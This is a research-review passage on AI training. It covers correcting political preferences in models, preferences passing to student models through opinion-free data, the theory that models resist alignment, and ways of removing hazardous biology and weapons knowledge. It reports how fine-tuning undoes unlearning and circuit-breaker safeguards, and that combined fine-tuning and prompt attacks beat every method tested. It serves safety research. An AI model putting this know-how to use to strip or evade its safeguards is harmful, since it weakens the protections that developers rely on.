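GRPO probably fails because it can reward only answers that the model gives. If a model gives the Republican answer once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO samples eight answers to each question, all eight will be the Democratic answer more than 99 percent of the time. They will then earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it trains the model on the Republican answer even if the model would not have produced it.

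The methods that most reliably correct a preference also tend to exaggerate whatever imbalance remains in the data, so developers face a trade-off. In their main results, Liu and colleagues show tests of restoring balance for one model and one pair of groups, but they report similar patterns in the other models.

### Preferences that survive correction

Two models can give the same survey answers but differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. Among models trained in two stages, this changed 58 percent of the relevant answers from those that had been neutral throughout, but only 5 to 7 percent from those that began with a clear preference and became neutral in the second stage.

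Changing the parameters gave a different pattern. The researchers fine-tuned models on answers that opposed their current preference. The fine-tuning changed 35 to 37 percent of answers in models whose second stage had reversed an earlier preference, and 20 to 26 percent in models whose second stage had kept it. With three stages, the figures were 62 to 83 percent and 25 to 28 percent. An old preference can therefore make a model easier to change back, even when its current answers no longer show it.

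Preferences also passed to other models through data that contained no opinions. The researchers had their Llama models answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering common sense, academic subjects and school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models agreed with a group more when the Llama model that wrote the answers leaned towards that group than when it leaned towards the other. This held for every training path, question set, pair of groups and smaller model.

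The students included Qwen and OLMo models, whereas Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning generally failed between models with different starting points. The students may have copied their teachers' habit of choosing certain option numbers, but this would explain only part of the effect, which also appeared with mathematics answers written out in full. A developer who uses another model's answers to teach arithmetic may also pass on some of that model's opinions.

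### Elasticity

Corrections may be fragile because models have a general tendency to return to pretrained behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity. It measures how closely a model fits a dataset by the compression rate, which is the length of the text after compression with the model divided by the original length.

Their theory treats each dataset as a spring whose stiffness is the dataset's size. When a little new training disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset changes according to

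size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same amount for every dataset

Olmo 3's pretraining used about 132 times as many tokens as its post-training. If new training worsened the model's fit to the pretraining text by 0.001 bits per token, the theory would predict that its fit to the post-training data would worsen by about 0.13 bits per token. The model would seem to lose its assistant behaviour long before it lost the ability to write English.

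Ji and colleagues tested two consequences on models with up to 13 billion parameters. The first, which they call resistance, is that moving away from the pretrained model should be harder than moving back. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on text written by the others. Training a later version on an earlier one's text gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. But some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the earlier versions' text may also have been easier to predict.

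The second consequence, rebound, is that a more thoroughly aligned model should revert faster. The researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe replies or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores dropped faster and ended up lower. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, a 2026 paper, extends the theory to the effects of individual training examples.

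The rebound results fit the theory but don't establish it. Training on unsafe replies pushes a model towards unsafe replies, which is different from returning it to its pretrained state. The score could also drop steeply and then level off because it has little further to fall.

The theory treats the model as compressing all its datasets together, which ignores the order of training. In practice, examples seen late in training have a large effect for their number. Otherwise, fine-tuning on a few thousand of them would do almost nothing. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a particular statistical distribution for the data and did not test elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment. Tice and colleagues withdrew their early claim that models drift back after unrelated training.

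### Three ways to remove knowledge

A developer may want a model to lack some knowledge altogether, such as how to make weapons. One approach is to filter the relevant documents out of the corpus before training. O'Brien and colleagues did this, as did Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Another approach is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose the knowledge. A third confines the knowledge to separate parts of the model that a developer can delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, compared all three.

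| Method | Knowledge targeted | Effect on other abilities | Effect of further training on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Biology with possible uses in weapons | No loss observed on unrelated tests | Knowledge stayed low through 300 million tokens |
| Filtering (Chen and colleagues) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No significant loss | No test |
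| Unlearning (Roland and colleagues) | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language | General predictions close to an ordinary model's | Knowledge mostly returned |
| Separable modules (Roland and colleagues) | The same four subjects | General predictions close to an ordinary model's | About as resistant as filtering |

### Leaving documents out

O'Brien and colleagues trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, which came to 8.4 percent of pretraining documents and 9.4 percent of midtraining documents. A looser version used a small classifier in midtraining to keep harmless documents that the keywords had flagged, and removed only 5 percent of midtraining documents. The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little,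 so they also removed many harmless biology documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

The standard multiple-choice test for this kind of knowledge can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer gives 46 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

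The filtered models resisted further training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. This is good evidence that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models rather than suppressed. With enough further training, any model could presumably learn the material from scratch.

Anthropic's filtering had a more modest effect, lowering accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent on a test where guessing gives 25 percent. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues describe the fall in that margin to 5.8 points as a 33 percent reduction.

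The researchers also found it hard to choose which documents to filter out. Of the classifiers they tried, a large model given written instructions did best on test documents written by a model. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to double-check what a cheaper classifier had flagged. Yet models trained on the filtered corpus answered the harmful questions slightly better than models trained without filtering. The researchers suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the invented test documents.

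Companies have begun to filter their own pretraining data in this way. According to the model card for one of its open models, quoted in Fortune (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies reveal very little about this filtering.

A filtered model lacks the facts that filtering removed, but it can still read and reason about them if someone supplies them. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This ability is a weakness in a model anyone can download, but a company that runs a model on its own servers could make use of it by giving only trusted users access to a database on the subject.

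The researchers also added documents with false information about biology, expecting this to strengthen the effect. It didn't, and in many cases the models' scores on the test rose. The researchers suspect the documents made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

### Unlearning

Roland and colleagues tested an unlearning method that trains a model to make its predictions on a chosen subject as uncertain as possible. The model then predicted text on that subject badly, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from the subject restored most of the lost performance. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 paper, cites many studies in which a few steps of such fine-tuning undid the effects of current unlearning methods. It proposes filtering individual tokens, rather than whole documents, out of the corpus.

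Some safeguards fail even when nobody is trying to break them. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal states when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, so a company adapting the model to its own documents could remove the protection by accident. The same fine-tuning did not change what the models trained on filtered data knew.

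One advantage of circuit breaking was that it stopped models from using dangerous passages in the prompt. Circuit breaking and filtering together protected better than either method alone, but no method tested withstood an attack that used both further training and information supplied in the prompt.

These failures are some of the best evidence for the "wrapper" view. Half a million tokens could hardly teach a model virology from scratch, so most of the knowledge that returned must still have been in the parameters. Edits to single facts may similarly leave the original fact in place.

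### Knowledge in separate modules

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of knowledge, so a developer who wants a version with virology and one without has to pretrain twice. Roland and colleagues avoid this with a method called GRAM, which adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward layer:

layer output = main part + Σ (switch for subject i × module i)

Each switch is 1 or 0. During training on a virology text, the main part of the model and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from the text, while the main part learns from it only some of the time (about half of cases in the largest comparison of methods). Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, which a developer can delete afterwards.

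The researchers score the result against an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training. In a small test on children's stories, deleting the module for stories about deadlines lowered the score on those stories to 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on them. Neither score is near zero, because most of what helps predict a story about a deadline also appears in other stories.

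The more realistic test trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of the four subjects. Each of the model's four modules can be switched on or off, which gives 16 possible setups, and a module's performance held steady when the others were on. Training LoRA adapters on top of a filtered model worked about as well with one subject at a time, but performance got worse when several adapters were active.

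Modules have another advantage when developers can't identify every sensitive document. The researchers removed the labels from half of the data, so that a filter let the unlabelled virology papers through. The score on subjects that were meant to be removed was then 0.85 with filtering but only 0.60 with GRAM. They think a module that has begun to specialise in a subject also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text about it, though they haven't tested this explanation directly.

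As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal became more effective relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues point out in a post about the work that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. They trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes. They also measured how well the models predict text, not what someone could do with their help, and did not test whether post-training breaks down the separation.

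Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any production model and may never use it. It also warns that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Making vaccines and making biological weapons draw on some of the same virology, so a developer who removes knowledge of weapons may also lose some knowledge of vaccines.
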